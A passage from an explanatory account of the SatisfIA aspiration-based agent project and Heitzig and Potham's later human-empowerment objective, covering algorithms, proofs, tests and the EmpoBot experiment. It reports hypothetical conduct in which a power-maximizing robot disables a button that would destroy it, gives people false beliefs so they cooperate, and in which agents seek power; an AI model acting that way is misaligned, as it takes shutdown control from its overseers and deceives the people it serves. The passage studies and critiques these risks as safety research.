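where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions, and *H* is zero at the end of the task. The second formula comes from asking which policy would cause the most disorder. A policy that takes action *a* with probability *p*ₐ produces an entropy of Σ *p*ₐ × [*H*(*s*, *a*) − log *p*ₐ]. This is largest when each *p*ₐ is proportional to exp *H*(*s*, *a*), and inserting those probabilities gives the formula. The agent works out this policy but doesn't follow it.

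Suppose a robot stands in front of two levers, each of which ends the task in its own known state. Both actions have a potential of 0, so the robot's state has a potential of log(1 + 1) = log 2, about 0.69. If a third lever leads to one of four other end states, all equally likely, pulling it has a potential of log 4, and the state's potential rises to log(1 + 1 + 4) = log 6, about 1.79. The most disordering policy would pull the third lever two thirds of the time, which makes all six end states equally likely. A robot choosing between a room with the third lever and a room without it would therefore tend to prefer the room without it, even if the robot had no reason to pull that lever.

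That is a sensible precaution against malfunctions, and the agent can calculate it in a single backward pass. But Dima and colleagues define disordering potential as the entropy of the sequence of states, while their formula also counts the agent's choice of action. Two buttons that do the same thing give a potential of log 2, although the future is certain. The result therefore depends on how finely the designer divides the actions.

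A deeper difficulty is that disorder is not the same as harm. An agent could destroy a forest predictably. People are also a large source of unpredictability, so an agent that prefers low potential for disorder has some reason to prefer situations where people can do less. Combining several criteria reduces the problem, and Dima and colleagues propose another that could help, which is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

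### The power-seeking objection

A commenter on the introduction cited work by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who had argued that satisficers and quantilizers, like maximizers, tend to seek power. Power here means access to many outcomes, which is useful for most goals. For example, if one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a hall from which three others can be reached, an agent whose goal is equally likely to be any of the four has to choose the hall three times out of four. Turner had concluded that no clever scheme based on expected utility avoids this tendency.

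Heitzig accepted the argument for maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers. But he had found no formal proof of the general claim, and he suspected that it assumes an agent that picks uniformly at random from some set of policies. His agents choose by explicit safety criteria, so he didn't see how the claim applied to them. He also wanted some of the criteria to measure power directly, for example by counting the states the agent could reach. Counting them might take too long in a complex environment, so the team was looking for approximations it could calculate step by step.

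His reply works when the task leaves the agent a choice. If the agent can fulfil its aspiration through either door, a criterion that penalizes power can steer it away from the hall. If only the hall leads to the goal, the agent has to go through it regardless of its safety criteria, and the counting argument applies to this agent as much as to a maximizer. The reply therefore depends on how demanding the request is, since a request to win a war may leave the agent fewer harmless options than a request for tea.

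The commenter also thought, as Seth had commented under the agenda, that the real problem was conflicting goals, not maximization. Heitzig answered that the system should refuse tasks that interfere with what other people want. He said this needed a separate design feature, which the team still had to find.

In the same exchange, Heitzig warned against relying on randomness for safety, because the dangerous ways of fulfilling a goal may not be rare enough for an agent that chooses at random to avoid them. The paper he co-wrote later that year is more optimistic and calls random choice among adequate actions a useful safety measure in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Heitzig's warning is safer to follow, because how rare the dangerous options are depends on the task, and neither the posts nor the paper estimates this for any realistic task.

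### The code

The team wrote two main programs. The older one extends webppl-agents, the library that accompanies *agentmodels.org*, and runs in small grid worlds. According to the README of SatisfIA's WebPPL repository, the new agent accepts a single number or an interval as its aspiration and selects actions with a loss function whose weights the user can adjust. The function's terms include the variance of the Total, the randomness of the policy, its deviation from a reference policy, and "messing potential", an earlier name for disordering potential. Another term measures power as the squared width of the interval of feasible Totals. This is easy to calculate but covers only power over the task's metric. For example, a robot sent out for apples could take over the city's power grid without affecting this term.

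The README gives no date for the last change and refers readers to a Python repository, satisfia, as the project's main code. The latest dated public version of that code is the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024), an archive from 5 August 2024. It contains agents that pursue goals with several metrics at once. The outlook had sketched such agents in April.

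The team had planned to follow its post on safety criteria with one introducing simple environments for testing those criteria, but that post never appeared. The sequence goes straight from the criteria to the outlook.

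## The 2024 paper and the turn to human power, 2024 to 2026

The algorithm of April 2024 handles one metric, but most real requests involve several. Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Jobst Heitzig and Joss Oliver extended it to any number of metrics in a paper for ADT 2024, an international conference on algorithmic decision theory. They released the paper in August 2024 and corrected it in February 2025.

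In one of their examples, an agent has to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, at no more than one euro each. The agent tracks three metrics: the number of apples, the number of oranges and the money spent. Its aspiration is now the set of points in three-dimensional space where the fruit adds up to ten and the cost is at most ten euros. The agent succeeds if the point formed by its expected Totals lies in this set.

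The set must be convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. This excludes some ordinary requests, such as "either ten apples or ten oranges, but no mixture", because the point halfway between the two, five of each, would be outside the set. The price limit holds only on average, so the agent may spend twelve euros half the time if it spends eight otherwise.

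### How the agent handles several metrics

With *d* metrics, the expected Totals the agent can reach form a many-sided body instead of an interval, and this body can have a huge number of corners. Dima and colleagues therefore replace it with a simplex that fits inside it. A simplex is the simplest such body and has only *d* + 1 corners (a triangle for two metrics, a tetrahedron for three). Each corner gives the expected Totals of one "reference policy". The agent calculates these Totals from every state and after every action, so each state and each action has its own simplex.

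To choose an action, the agent draws a line from the centre of its aspiration set to each corner of the current state's simplex. For each corner, it picks a candidate from the actions whose own simplex touches that line. It also picks one candidate freely from all its actions, for a total of *d* + 2 candidates. Then it shifts a copy of the aspiration set into each candidate's simplex and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit.

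The agent then chooses the probabilities with which to mix the candidates, using linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. The average of the copies must lie inside the original aspiration set, and the freely chosen candidate must be as likely as that constraint allows. The safety criteria are used to choose this candidate, while the others keep the average inside the set. After each action, the agent moves its aspiration to the corresponding place in the new state's simplex, as it did with intervals, and shrinks it again if necessary.

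Suppose a client wants an agent to buy five apples and five oranges on average, but the shop sells only crates. One crate holds 20 apples, another 20 oranges, and a mixed crate eight apples and four oranges. The agent can also buy nothing. If it freely picks the mixed crate, the best mixture is to buy that crate with probability 62.5%, the crate of oranges with probability 12.5%, and nothing otherwise. This gives an average of 0.625 × 8 = 5 apples and 0.625 × 4 + 0.125 × 20 = 5 oranges. Without the mixed crate, the agent would have to buy nothing half the time and each of the other crates a quarter of the time.

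Smaller copies are easier to combine, so shrinking them lets the agent give its free choice a higher probability. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that reduces the volume of the aspiration set by equal amounts. In a task of ten steps, the set loses a tenth of its original volume at each step and ends as a single point. The agent could instead cut off the parts that don't fit. This would leave larger sets, but they would gain edges at every step and soon take a lot of computation to handle.

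The method also covers goals about probabilities. If a metric equals 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its expected Total is the probability of that event. A client could ask for at least a 95% chance of tea and at most a 1% chance of a kitchen fire. But somebody has to think of the fire beforehand, and the worst accidents may be ones that nobody thought of.

### What Dima and colleagues proved and tested

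Dima and colleagues proved that a suitable mixture always exists. The centre of the aspiration set lies inside the state's simplex, so one can weight the arrows from the centre to the corners so that they cancel out. Each counterweight's copy has moved along one of these arrows, so with the right probabilities the shifts cancel out too. The expected Totals therefore end up in the aspiration set, as long as the set contains a feasible point and the world model meets the same conditions as before.

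They also proved that the computation needed for each decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and, if the aspiration set is itself a simplex, at most with the fourth power of *d*. Doubling the number of metrics can therefore multiply the computation by sixteen, but this growth is still much slower than exponential.

Dima and colleagues have no such proof for finding the reference policies. The agent needs *d* + 1 policies whose expected Totals surround a point in the aspiration set. It picks a random direction from that point and works backwards through the environment to find a policy whose Totals lie roughly in that direction. It then searches on the opposite side from the policies it has found so far, and stops once some *d* + 1 of them surround the point. The researchers conjecture that the average number of attempts grows in proportion to *d*. Because the search compares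 angles, its result depends on the units. Pricing the fruit in cents instead of euros could produce different reference policies.

To test the conjecture, they generated random environments shaped like trees. Each had ten steps, two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action, which makes about a million end states. Every Delta was a random number between 0 and 1. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight, and the average number of attempts was always below 2*d* + 1, which is 17 for eight metrics.

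The figure 2*d* + 1 is the average for an agent that picks its directions at random. With one metric, for example, the first policy lands on one side of the target, and a random search needs two more attempts on average to land on the other. The result supports the conjecture for trees of this kind. But the target was a Total of 5 in every metric, the middle of the possible range from 0 to 10, which is easier to surround than the targets closer to the edge that an ambitious client would ask for.

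The other test is a video of a single run on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the centre and has ten steps. At each step, it can move to a neighbouring square or stay put. Every square has two random values, which the agent collects when it is there. During the run, its aspiration set shrinks smoothly to a point inside the original set.

Dima and colleagues used the trees to measure search time and the grid to show that the agent can keep track of its aspiration. Neither environment contains a side effect to avoid or a proxy that diverges from what somebody wants, and the team ran no maximizer for comparison. The tests therefore provide no evidence on whether the agent is safer than a maximizer.

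For environments too complex for exact planning, Dima and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to find the reference policies. They mention encouraging preliminary results with one metric but give no numbers. If their conjecture is right, the agent would need far fewer rounds of learning than it would with an earlier method for convex goals. That earlier method may need a hundred times as many rounds to make its error ten times smaller.

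### An agent that empowers people

In 2025 Heitzig turned from limiting the power of agents to increasing the power of the people around them. With Ram Potham, an independent researcher, he designed an AI system whose only objective is to increase human power and spread it fairly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents the design and a first experiment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives most of its formulas from explicit axioms. Neither paper mentions SatisfIA or cites the 2024 paper.

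Power here means the ability to reach many different goals. For each goal a person might have, the agent estimates *C*, the probability that the person would reach it if they wanted to, with a discount for delay. The person's power, measured in bits, is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ is a number above 1, usually 2. Somebody who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Somebody who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The agent doesn't have to know what anybody actually wants, but it needs a good model of how people with each goal would behave.

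The power of a whole population is

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more weight to those with the least power. A further formula combines the values of *P* over time and penalizes fluctuation and uncertainty. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1, so that no gain for one other person with at least one bit can make up for taking away somebody's last bit.

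That protection is weaker than it sounds, because by the same formula the agent would take one person's last bit if this raised two other people from one bit each to more than two bits each. Under the general condition in the 2026 paper, ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person against gains for eight billion others.

In the 2025 experiment, a robot shared a small grid world with a simulated person stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is good evidence that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without a specified task, but with only one person in the world, the experiment didn't test conflicts of interest between people.

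Heitzig and Potham also worked out what the agent would do in some simple situations. It would offer people many options, but not so many that they make mistakes, and it would sometimes ask for confirmation. In the 2025 calculation, the agent asks for confirmation twice before obeying a person who errs 10% of the time. The 2026 version also counts the delay caused by the first round of questions, and the agent asks only once.

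Some predictions are less reassuring. The robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would end its help for good. In one calculation from 2025, a person can reach about 100 goals with the robot's help, and the chance that they destroy it is one in a thousand at each step. The robot leaves the destroy button working only if the person could still reach at least about 92 goals without the robot. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if this made them cooperate.

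Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such behaviour is undesirable, since the agent does it only when, by the agent's own measure, it increases human power. But a robot that overestimates its usefulness would also disable the button, just when people would need the button most. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach.

### Soft maximization and the earlier rule

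Heitzig and Potham define long-term human power as a function of the state of the world, and the SatisfIA team had not wanted any highly capable agent to maximize such a function. Heitzig and Potham's agent maximizes human power only "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always the best one. In the door experiment, if one action had half the expected disempowerment of another, the fully trained agent was 32 times as likely to choose it.

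The team had used nearly the same rule in 2024, when it recommended a softmin over safety criteria. But that rule only chose among actions that already fit an aspiration. The new design has no aspiration, and more power always counts as better.

*GSAI Seminar October 2025* (Lummis, 2025) announced a talk Heitzig was to give on 9 October 2025 in a monthly online series on AI with safety guarantees. According to the abstract, an agent that fully maximized the metric would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, if one accepts its world model and definition of power. Heitzig still proposed soft maximization because the world model may be wrong and the metric may miss some aspects of power. Both papers support soft maximization with the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that he had used against maximizers in 2023.

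This explains the word "soft" but not the return to an objective function, and neither paper discusses the earlier rule. The new agent is an optimizer by the standard Heitzig had applied to quantilizers, since its rule maximizes the sum of expected score and a bonus for randomness.

The best argument for the change is probably that power is easier to formalize than welfare, because an agent can estimate what people are able to do without knowing what is good for them. This makes a bad error less likely. But Heitzig's 2023 argument applied to any objective that is not almost perfect, and Heitzig and Potham expect their own objective to be imperfect.

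Softness also creates a risk. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that opens boxes of switches, some of which would destroy the world. Because the robot never rules out an action completely, there is some chance it will flip such a switch. They suggest that when the robot plans, it should assume it will make more mistakes than it really does, so that it stays away from such switches.

The 2026 paper also contains an alternative much closer to SatisfIA. The agent could pursue some other task and treat human power as a constraint, taking only actions that are not expected to reduce that power in the long run. Heitzig and Potham didn't analyse this version in detail and warned that such constraints might be impossible to meet.

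### The EMPO agent and the project since 2025

In 2026 Heitzig tried the idea on an existing language model. His bot, EmpoBot (also called EMPO), runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On his forum profile, Heitzig links to it as a bot that posts about his "main project". The profile also includes his comment describing the experiment.

The bot's instructions give it one purpose, to increase long-term human power, and add in brackets that it should not maximize that power. They include a version of the equations from the papers. They also tell the bot to assume that it might stop working or turn against people at any time, so that it doesn't make people too dependent on it.

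Heitzig was impressed by how well the bot reasoned about its purpose in hundreds of posts, but he wasn't convinced that it acted accordingly. The bot soon concluded that it could hardly empower people by talking only to other bots, and asked him for an account on X, where it now posts daily. It also kept forgetting the remark in brackets and told people it was trying to maximize human empowerment.

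The bot doesn't test the metric, because a language model that reads equations as text doesn't calculate anybody's power. But its mistake illustrates why SatisfIA wanted people to write the decision algorithm themselves, a view Heitzig still holds.

In the same comment he sketched a system he would trust more. A trained world model predicts what would happen, and other trained components score each action for qualities such as honesty and harmlessness. A hard-coded algorithm first discards every action with more than a small probability of reducing human power. It then combines the scores of each remaining action and picks one at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. This design keeps SatisfIA's separation of the world model from the decision rule. But a higher combined score is again better, so the agent still has no aspiration in the sense of the 2024 paper.

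Heitzig has also continued to work on world models. He and Potham cite a 2026 paper of his on prediction systems as a possible help with forecasts that change the behaviour they predict. SatisfIA's undated website still describes aspiration-based agents as an ongoing project. In the corrected version of the multi-metric paper, dated February 2025, the four authors thank the project's members, AI Safety Camp and SPAR. Heitzig and Potham released their first paper on human power five months later.
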